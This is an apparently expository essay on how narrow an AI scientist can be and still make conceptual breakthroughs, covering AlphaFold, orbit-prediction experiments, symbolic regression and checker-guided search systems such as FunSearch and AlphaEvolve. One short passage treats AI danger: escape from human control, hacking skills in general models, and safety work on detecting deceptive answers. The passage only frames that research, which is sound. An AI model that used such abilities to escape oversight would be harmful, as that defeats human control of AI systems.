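# How narrow an AI scientist can be and still make conceptual breakthroughs

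## What "narrow" and "conceptual breakthrough" mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems used in scientific research do a single job. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Others are general-purpose language models, which are trained on text and tasks from many fields and can do most of the work that people do on a computer. Both kinds have given scientists results they wanted. It is less clear which kind can produce the rare results that change how scientists in a field think, as relativity and the periodic table did, and how much a system has to know outside its own subject to produce them.

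A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers adjust the numbers until the function is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Most then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists research tasks the finished model can do, including summarising papers, debugging software and proposing experiments. A research agent is a language model connected to tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment and allowed to plan and carry out many research steps in a row.

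The score in reinforcement learning can come from human raters or from an automatic checker, a program that scores or verifies a result without human judgement. Duede and Friedman describe a simple checker in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. It is for the bin-packing problem, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The checker runs a proposed packing rule on a test sequence, rejects the rule if any bin overflows, and otherwise scores it as minus the number of bins used.

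In mathematics the usual checker is Lean, a programming language for proofs. Every inference has to be written out as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is much stricter than asking a second language model to judge the proof. A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem.

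### Five ways of being narrow

King uses "AI Scientist" only for systems that form hypotheses, test them by experiment and revise them, so a protein predictor does not qualify, even if its predictions are valuable. "Narrow AI scientist" is a looser term for any AI system that contributes to research while its developers or users confine some part of it to a small area. That part can be any of five things, and a system can be narrow in one and broad in another.

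The most obvious way an AI scientist can be narrow is in its training data, the material the network learned from. It can also be narrow in its objective, which is what training rewards, such as small errors in atomic positions, proofs that pass, or answers that human raters like. Its tools and actions can be narrow too. A system that can only print coordinates is narrower in this respect than one that can run code, search the internet or operate a robot. Another dimension is the range of problems, meaning those the system can take on or those its users allow it to, which can differ a great deal. The last is the length of independent work, meaning how many steps the system takes before a person looks at what it has done.

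Here are three systems on all five counts. The theorem prover is a specialised network that writes proofs in Lean.

| | Protein-structure predictor | Theorem prover | General-purpose model used only for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Narrow: protein sequences and measured structures | Fairly narrow: mathematical text and formal proofs | Broad: text and code from almost every field |
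| Objective | Narrow: atoms close to their measured positions | Narrow: a proof that the checker accepts | Broad: likely text, good ratings, success at many sorts of task |
| Tools and actions | None beyond its output | The proof checker | Whatever the user connects |
| Range of problems | One | Any statement that fits the proof language | Mathematics by the user's choice, nearly anything by ability |
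| Length of independent work | One prediction | One theorem, sometimes after a long search | Potentially long, over many linked steps |

Only the predictor is narrow in every sense. The theorem prover has a single objective, but it can work in both number theory and geometry, and some provers start out as general language models, so even their training data is broad. For the general-purpose model, only the assignment is certain to be narrow. Asking it only for lemmas doesn't remove what it learned about chemistry or computer security.

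A system can also combine broad and narrow parts. In Duede and Friedman's bin-packing case, the proposals came from a language model with extra training on a large body of computer code, but none aimed at mathematics in particular. Everything around the model, from the single problem to the scoring program, was narrow. Calling such a system "narrow" without saying which part is narrow would obscure the main question of whether the language model's breadth contributed to the result.

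### Sorting discoveries

A conceptual breakthrough is a result that introduces a new concept, principle or mathematical framework and changes which questions researchers can ask. A new answer within an existing framework does not count, even if it is very hard to find. Several writers have drawn this distinction in different places.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A is a new solution or capability. Human examples include transistors and antennas, and AI examples include protein-structure prediction, weather forecasting and fast approximations of expensive simulations. Category B is a new equation or law. Human examples include Kepler's laws of planetary motion, the band theory of semiconductors and the Standard Model of particle physics. AI examples include a formula for the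 concentration of dark matter, found by symbolic regression (a search for an equation that fits the data), and compact expressions for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. Category C is a new mathematical framework or principle, such as calculus, field theory or general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues put a question mark in place of an AI example for this category.

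They wrote in July 2026, before the AI proofs of that autumn. They also extend the categories to mathematics, using old formulas for constants such as π and e as examples of Category A. Many of these formulas turned out to be special cases of the theory of continued fractions (Category B), and a recent framework called conservative matrix fields unifies them (Category C). One of the two papers they cite for that framework has "algorithm-assisted discovery" in its title, so a computer played some part in at least one Category C result, though nobody would say it invented the framework alone.

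The categories do not rank results by importance. Laughlin's theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which described a new kind of quantum fluid, is in Category A. Shalyt and colleagues are less worried about the empty cell than about how physicists reach their best results. They think current systems are good at induction (judging how well a hypothesis fits data) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what a theory implies). Einstein did neither when he started from principles of symmetry, guessed a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for evidence. Laughlin's theory also began with a guess constrained by symmetry and simplicity. A result's category therefore does not determine how it was reached, and a missing Category C result does not by itself prove that AI cannot guess from principles.

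Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide the work of science, rather than its results, into what they call the easy problem and the hard problem. In the easy problem, a scientist has already specified the input, the output and a way to compare the output with the truth. Only optimisation remains, though it may take years of brilliant engineering. The hard problem is coming up with the problem, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it has to obey. Scientists usually do this more than once, going back to change the question when they find a contradiction or notice that the theory could cover more than they had thought.

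Their best illustration is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal gave off a substance called phlogiston when heated, so they had trouble explaining why lead got heavier. STAHLp, a program by Rose and Langley, starts from two beliefs of the time: that mercury consists of calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together, these imply that the calx breaks down into itself, phlogiston and the gas, which is absurd. The program looks for the revision that affects the fewest other beliefs, and the one it picks adds the gas, oxygen, to the reaction.

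STAHLp's programmers supplied the hard part of this discovery, which the French chemist Lavoisier had to work out himself. They gave the program oxygen as a possible ingredient, even though chemists in continental Europe at the time did not think of air as something that could combine chemically with other substances. They also chose its two starting beliefs from a mass of conflicting observations. Its test for absurdity assumes that mass is conserved, whereas many people then thought that substances could dissipate into nothing.

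I find no reason to doubt the reading of STAHLp, but it covers less ground than Battleday and Gershman want.

The three cases, from chemistry, physics and biology, are all single-task programs. A general-purpose model's training text includes thousands of scientists' accounts of how they framed their problems. Only later evidence can show whether this helps with the hard problem.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science from scientific revolutions in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, most research is normal science, which takes place under a paradigm, a body of shared theory, methods and model achievements that gives scientists puzzles and the means to solve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, a crisis occurs when especially troublesome puzzles, called anomalies, accumulate and scientists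 lose confidence in the paradigm. If a rival paradigm then replaces the old one, the change is a scientific revolution.

Kuhn saw value in the narrowness of normal science. The areas it investigates are "minuscule", but the restriction forces people to study some part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never reach, and extraordinary problems emerge only after normal research has prepared the ground. This argument for narrow work also applies to narrow machines, since a system that never forms a new concept could still find an anomaly that someone else needs a new concept to explain.

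### Where the schemes disagree

The definitions agree on extreme cases. One more protein structure is a new solution, an easy problem and a piece of normal science, and general relativity is none of these. The definitions disagree about laws. Shalyt and colleagues give laws their own category, while Kuhn counted Boyle's law of gases and Coulomb's law of electrical attraction as normal science. People who measured electrical forces with ordinary balances had found no simple regularity. Coulomb found one with special apparatus for measuring the force between point charges, which he built because electrical theory already held that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Several of his contemporaries had predicted the result.

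Battleday and Gershman have the same complaint about AI Feynman, a program that recovers physical formulas from tables of numbers. In its gravity problem, one column is already Newton's gravitational constant. A law found this way belongs in Category B, but it also solves an easy problem. So unless the system also worked out what to measure, a new law is weaker evidence of conceptual ability than its place between solutions and frameworks suggests.

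A second dispute is about how often scientists need to do the hard part, which is formulating problems. For Kuhn, a paradigm gives a community its criterion for choosing problems, so scientists doing normal science can choose well largely because they have absorbed the paradigm. Battleday and Gershman reply that normal science does not supply ready-made optimisation problems, as first-year graduate students find out when they look for a topic. If they are right, a system that cannot formulate problems lacks an ability that scientists need in their ordinary work, not only during rare paradigm shifts.

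Duede and Friedman define a discovery without mentioning concepts, as something that either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. They argue that the discoverer needs no general knowledge of the field. Their example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who as a second-year doctoral student noticed an odd recurring signal in the output of a radio telescope and so discovered the pulsar, before she could explain what it was. The example is good support for crediting narrow systems with discoveries, but it is a poorer guide to breakthroughs, because it took Antony Hewish and others, who together knew a good deal of astrophysics, to establish that the signal came from a new kind of object.

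Borderline cases are easier to settle by comparing the questions researchers could ask before and after the result. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of the Schwarzschild metric, an exact solution of Einstein's equations that describes space and time around a spherical mass. It is technically one more solution, but it led to the ideas of black holes and horizons. Researchers could already ask for such a solution and check it by substitution, so the metric itself counts as a new answer to an existing question. The breakthrough lies in the later work that turned its strange features into concepts.

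The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, also doesn't count as a conceptual breakthrough for now. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. On that account, it is a new solution to an old and exactly stated problem. It would count as a conceptual breakthrough if mathematicians found in it a concept that let them pose questions they could not pose before.

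### Breadth and danger

Two questions follow. How much breadth does a conceptual breakthrough need, and does that breadth bring danger with it?

King gives a reason to expect that an AI scientist needs little breadth. Scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one mainly needs its direct scientific context, not "comprehensive knowledge of vegetables, politics" and the rest of the world. Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from mathematics, where only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once. Both could be right about different parts of research. King's argument fits problems whose scope is already set, and is weakest when the research consists of deciding what that scope should be.

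Danger here means abilities that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause catastrophic harm, for example through hacking, weapons design or escape from human control. A program that did nothing except design poisons would be dangerous despite being narrow on all five counts. The worry about general-purpose models is that the skills that make a good researcher, such as writing code, planning over many steps and finding flaws in a complicated system, also make a good hacker.

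People who hope to use AI for safety research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control, need answers to both questions. Part of their work has the form of an easy problem, such as building a better detector of deceptive answers given a set of test cases. Other parts have no agreed formulation, such as deciding what would count as good evidence that a system more capable than its overseers is honest. If narrow systems can help with those parts, developers could build them without dangerous abilities. If only broad models can help, safety researchers have to get that help in the window between the arrival of assistants that substantially speed up research and the arrival of assistants with dangerous abilities, which may be short.

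## Predicting from data: protein folding and other single-task systems

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA cheaply, but measuring the shape of a single protein takes months or years of laboratory work. Predicting the shape from the order alone had been an open problem for about fifty years when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test in 2020. AlphaFold 2 is narrow on all five counts, so it helps show what a system can do without breadth.

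### From a sequence to a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose user supplies the order of the amino acids in one protein. Search programs then look through databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other organisms, and line them up under the original. This alignment contains clues about the protein's shape because, when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other mutates too. Two positions that change together across species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

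The alignment goes into the Evoformer, a stack of 48 neural-network blocks that works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and holds the network's current estimate of how the two relate. Each block updates the pair table from the alignment and uses the pair table to set how much weight each part of the alignment gets. The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist. If position A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the triangles it forms with other positions.

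A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into a shape. The pieces don't have to stay joined during this step, so the module can fix one region without moving the rest of the chain. The program then feeds the result back in and runs the whole network again, for four passes in all.

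A small extra network in AlphaFold estimates how accurate the predicted structure is at each amino acid. Biologists need these estimates because AlphaFold outputs a whole structure even when parts of it are little better than guesses. Across 10,795 protein chains released after the training data cutoff, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.76.

AlphaFold learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, using entries released up to April 2018. Training adjusted the network so that predicted atoms were closer to the measured ones. DeepMind then had the trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and kept the confident predictions. Training a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures improved accuracy considerably.

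The blind test was CASP, which has run since 1994. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, competitors receive sequences and predict the structures while laboratories are still measuring them, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

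AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness in steps. Boltz-2, a 2025 system from outside DeepMind, also estimates how tightly a drug binds to its target. These successors handle more kinds of problems, but they still output structures and numbers that they learned to predict from examples.

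### What people had done first

Biologists had defined the input, the output and the measure of success for structure prediction long before AlphaFold, so its designers did not have to find a question. This makes structure prediction a clear case of what Battleday and Gershman call an easy problem. Because of CASP, everyone in the field also agreed on what counted as progress.

The data were a far larger investment, even though they covered only one subject. Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, and sequencing projects had collected billions of sequences, many of them from soil and seawater. AlphaFold depends on both. Its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the large sequence databases, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points out of 100, with a few proteins accounting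 for most of the loss.

Conditions were similar in weather forecasting and materials science. GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast the weather from decades of global records, in which a conventional physics-based model had filled the gaps between measurements. Shalyt and colleagues note that systems of this kind often beat traditional solvers without explicitly representing the fluid dynamics. GNoME, another DeepMind network, predicts which crystals will be stable, and found 2.2 million new ones. Djajadikerta writes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that the vast majority came from substitutions within known structure types, such as swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table.

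### Is prediction enough?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure but does not explain how the protein folds. Jumper and colleagues claim only to address the "structure prediction component" of the folding problem. To look inside the network, they trained a separate structure module for each Evoformer block and extracted 192 successive predictions of a protein's shape. These predictions improve smoothly, but they are stages in a calculation, and nothing in the training data would make them match the stages a real protein goes through as it folds.

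Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can predict their shape without being told that the haem is there, because it is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, whatever the physical cause. That is useful to a biologist who wants the structure, but a theory of how these proteins fold would be wrong if it left out the haem.

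Some biologists would regard this as a petty complaint. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay for the Lasker medical research award, calls AlphaFold a revolutionary advance that has already increased the pace and creativity of work in chemistry, biology and medicine. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that before AlphaFold, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and it predicts structures for nearly all human proteins. Laboratories also use AlphaFold's predictions to interpret their own X-ray and electron-microscope data.

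Rothman is right that AlphaFold is a scientific advance, and it is also a discovery on Duede and Friedman's definition, since it bridges a gap in knowledge. But it is not a conceptual breakthrough. Biologists can now answer an old question for almost any protein, and the answers prompt new experiments, but AlphaFold did not supply a new concept for framing them.

Relying on predictors may also narrow research. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This is probably because AI works best where data are already plentiful. The study covers all of science, so it doesn't show that AlphaFold narrowed biology.

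### An experiment with planets

Accurate prediction might still lead to deeper understanding. Kepler's laws described how planets move, and Newton later explained the motion with a force. A network that became good enough at predicting orbits might form something like the concept of gravity on its own.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as sequences of numbers. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these sequences alone to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had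 not moved.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their future motion. They made 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on those quantities, trained the network a little further on each, and examined how it filled in the rest. A network that relied on those quantities would give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

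They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used symbolic regression to find an equation that fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples and got five different equations, all absurd. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple algorithm that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failures.

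Djajadikerta takes the result to mean that the network "acquired no representation of gravity". The experiment doesn't establish this, because Vafa and colleagues tested the network after more training, which might have damaged a representation the network already had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and argue that such damage occurred. They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal activity, to read out the force. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the extra training, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed some of the information needed to estimate the force.

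Internò and colleagues blame the narrowness of the extra training data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could discard information about speed and distance. This plausibly explains the first force test by Vafa and colleagues, which used only our own solar system. It is less convincing for the five absurd laws, because that test used thousands of systems with stars of varied mass. The equation that Internò and colleagues recovered with their probe is also only approximate, with a leftover expression in distance and mass added to the inverse-square term.

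Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They point out that many quantities can be read from a network's activity, and a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. Both findings could well be true, since the network may contain enough information to work out the force and still not rely on that information on a new task.

In a second reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the original network did so badly because splitting each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols had prevented it from learning a good map of space. Inside the network, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clumps. They gave a new network continuous coordinates and added a little noise to its inputs during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it received.

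When the network was given 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead (R² = 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's laws because they give the planet's location and velocity. However, the network given 100 positions predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have rejected the Newtonian one.

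This is the most useful of the three results for judging narrow AI scientists. A small network trained only on orbits can contain a variable that behaves like force, so the lack of broad training data is not an absolute barrier. But Liu and colleagues, unlike Newton, knew in advance that two positions would suffice and that they should look for force.

### Programs that write equations

Symbolic regression can also be the main tool of discovery. A symbolic regression program combines variables with operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, tests how well each formula fits the data, and favours short formulas over long ones. The output is an equation that a physicist can read, criticise and apply elsewhere. AI Feynman, one of the best-known programs, recovered all 100 test equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software, according to Djajadikerta.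 Physicists already knew these equations, and the program received clean data with the relevant variables chosen in advance.

An equation is easier to check than a network, but it can be just as wrong. Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to probes of networks that simulate gases in space. For one turbulent gas, it gave the energy as 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct 1.5. For a supernova, which the networks had predicted poorly, it still returned a simple formula, but the formula implied an unphysical relation between energy and pressure.

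Symbolic regression also cannot use a variable that nobody recorded. Djajadikerta's example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr believed that bad air collected in low places, and he chose what to record based on that belief. The real cause was contaminated river water. A program given his records could have found a more accurate formula for the effect of elevation, but it could not have discovered the microbe that caused the disease.

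Even with the right variables, a system may not be able to tell which law produced its data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows with distance. If the two are equally strong at one distance, a planet started there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law, so no amount of data from that orbit can distinguish them. Releasing the planet from rest at twice the distance distinguishes them at once, because the spring-like pull there is eight times as strong as gravity. Someone therefore has to choose the experiment that tells the laws apart, and neither a predictor nor an equation-finder does that on its own.

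### When people finish the job

In two cases, mathematicians used a narrow system to find a pattern and then came up with the idea that explained it themselves. The first case concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot, and others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Marc Lackenby and András Juhász suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how.

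*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021) describes how a team from DeepMind trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. The network did far better than chance, which showed that the signature and the invariants were related. The team then measured how strongly each input affected the output, and three inputs stood out. Lackenby and Juhász combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it was roughly twice the signature, with an error limited by the knot's volume. They later found counterexamples, added another geometric quantity to the error term, and proved the corrected statement.

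The network therefore confirmed a hunch and cut a long list of variables down to three. The mathematicians chose the question, defined the concept, repaired the conjecture and wrote the proof. The natural slope is a new concept, though a modest one compared with general relativity.

The machine did less in the second case. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, such as y² = x³ − x, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. For each prime number p, mathematicians can count the solutions in remainders after division by p and record the difference from the expected count. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had found that simple machine-learning programs could sort curves by rank using these differences. Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, tried to find out why by averaging the differences over many curves of the same rank and plotting the averages against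 p. The averages rose and fell in waves, and the waves for ranks zero and one were roughly mirror images.

The four published the pattern in 2022 as *Murmurations of elliptic curves*, after the shifting shapes that flocks of starlings make. Other mathematicians then found similar waves in related families of objects, and Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for one of them. The programs had shown only that the lists contained information about rank, but this gave the four a reason to look for a pattern. They found the waves by ordinary averaging, which anyone could have tried decades earlier.

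Both systems were narrow in data, objective and range of problems. They still helped people form new concepts because an expert asked why their predictions worked. Many experts have worked with AlphaFold too, but the pattern behind its predictions may be too complicated to put into a short formula.

### Has AI for physics gone backwards?

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has moved in the opposite direction from human physics. Physics began by predicting patterns, such as eclipses, then found laws like Kepler's, and later developed theories built on principles. Early AI programs such as BACON and Eureqa produced equations, while the most prominent recent systems, including AlphaFold and GraphCast, make predictions without giving equations. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to the incentives and practical choices of the people who build the systems, and say it is not a universal law or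 a timeline of AI designs.

With those qualifications, the claim is partly right. The best-known single-task systems of the past several years are predictors, and the orbit experiments show that rewarding accuracy can favour Kepler's approach over Newton's. But the evidence is a selection of famous examples, not a count of systems or results, and the most famous, AlphaFold, comes from biology. The order of events is also less neat than the claim suggests. Jumper and colleagues mention that neural networks have a long history in protein structure prediction but did not work very well until recently. Equation-finding also continued, and Shalyt and colleagues' list of AI-discovered laws includes recent formulas from language models.

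Giving up equations isn't always a loss. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physical laws tend to be simple where events at one scale can be separated from events at another. In much of chemistry and biology the scales can't be separated, and an accurate prediction may be the best available result. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether protein folding has a hidden law or is irreducibly complicated.

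The claim is weakest for general-purpose models, which can write equations as easily as predictions. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of tests in simulated worlds with their own physics, the model has to run experiments and then state the law as computer code with an explanation. Given 16 rounds of experiments in a world with gravity, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a force inversely proportional to distance, rather than to distance squared. Its explanation was that this is the natural form of gravity in two dimensions, a mathematical result that a network trained only on orbits could not have learned.

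## Searching with an automatic checker

AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. In much of mathematics and programming, nobody knows the answer yet, but a computer can quickly check whether a proposed answer is right or measure how good it is. Google DeepMind has built several systems that rely on such checks. AlphaTensor (2022) searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, in fewer steps. FunSearch (2023), the source of Duede and Friedman's bin-packing example, searches for short programs. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof (both 2024) search for proofs, and AlphaEvolve (2025) rewrites longer programs to raise a score.

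All five run some version of this loop:

```
pool = a few simple starting candidates
repeat until the budget runs out:
    examples  = pick from pool, favouring high scores
    candidate = propose(examples)
    score     = check(candidate)
    if candidate is valid: add it to pool with its score
return the best candidate in pool
```

The main difference between them is what does the proposing.

| System | Proposer | What it proposes | Checker |
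|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Network trained only on matrix multiplication | Steps of a multiplication method | Exact algebra |
| FunSearch | Small language model with extra training on code | One short function | Program that runs the function and scores the result |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model trained on computer-generated geometry proofs | An extra point or line | Program that deduces geometric facts |
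| AlphaProof | Network trained on code, mathematics and Lean proofs | The next step of a proof | Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini, a general-purpose model | Changes to a program | Scoring program written by the user |

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof also retrain the proposer on the results of their own attempts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model as it is and change only the examples in its prompt.

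### Why the checker has to be cheap

Suppose each candidate independently has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of succeeding. The chance that N candidates all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. That chance is 63% with a million candidates and 95% with three million.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used about a million proposals for their FunSearch results and typically ran the checks on 150 ordinary processors. At a minute per check, 150 processors could check a million proposals in under five days. A mathematician who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167,000 hours, which is more than 90 years of full-time work. If the mathematician also wrongly accepted one bad proposal in a thousand, the real success would be among about a thousand false ones.

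The formula only roughly describes a single run, because the loop builds each proposal on earlier successes. It fits repeated runs better. On FunSearch's hardest problem, only 4 of 140 runs reached the best result, so it would take about 24 runs to have a 50% chance of reaching it again.

### Cap sets and matrices

That problem was about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with n coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines may wrap around from one edge of the grid to the other. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only when n is six or less.

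Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves wrote most of the program for finding cap sets. The program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a version that gave every point the same priority. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and the heading of a third for the model to complete. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs so that the search would not settle on one idea too early. Every four hours, it replaced the weaker half of the populations with copies of good programs from the rest. The best run produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

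FunSearch also helped improve a more general result, the proven lower bound on the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. The bound rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the biggest gain in 20 years. The upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains. Another search guided by a language model, *X-evolve* (2025), reached 2.2203. The mathematician Eric Naslund announced a further lower bound in September 2026, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) followed in November.

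Matrix multiplication allows a more direct comparison between a specialised proposer and a general one. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes 49. Large matrices can be cut into 4×4 blocks of smaller ones, so any saving repeats at every level. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, the lowest known count was 49 until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

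AlphaEvolve improved a search program, which then found this method. It started with a standard optimisation program and made 15 rounds of changes, such as adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38.

A broad model therefore did better than a specialist on the specialist's own problem. This is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks, because AlphaEvolve came three years later and nobody compared the two systems on equal computing budgets. Conventional search also still produces records. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) improved them for several more matrix sizes by making small algebraic changes to known methods, without using a language model to propose the changes. *A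 non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, improved the 4×4 result by removing the need for complex numbers. The minimum number of multiplications for the 4×4 case could be anywhere from 34 to 48, according to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026).

For very large matrices, mathematicians study an exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply them grows with their size. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists only human proofs in its history of the record for the lowest exponent, but *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) has now applied AlphaEvolve to this problem too.

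AlphaEvolve's most practical result also involves matrices. Training Gemini relies on a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles that suit the chip. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule for choosing tile sizes, with the running time on real chips as the score. They used half of the matrix shapes collected from users for the search and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that this kernel takes up only about a twentieth of training. Even so, a general-purpose model slightly sped up the training of its own successors, and the automated search took days instead of the months that engineers had needed.

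### Climbing towards a proof

FunSearch can improve cap sets in small steps because each one can be slightly larger than the last. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's range because a proof either passes or fails. DeepMind's theorem provers needed another way to tell promising attempts from hopeless ones.

In AlphaGeometry, a deduction program works out every fact that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram and the deduction program runs again. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a competition for school students.

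AlphaProof works in Lean and covers more of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has two outputs. One suggests the next step of the proof, and the other estimates how many steps remain. Lean does not measure how close a partial proof is to completion, so a search program uses the network's estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend.

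AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. For practice, it needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of these statements did not match the original problems exactly, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

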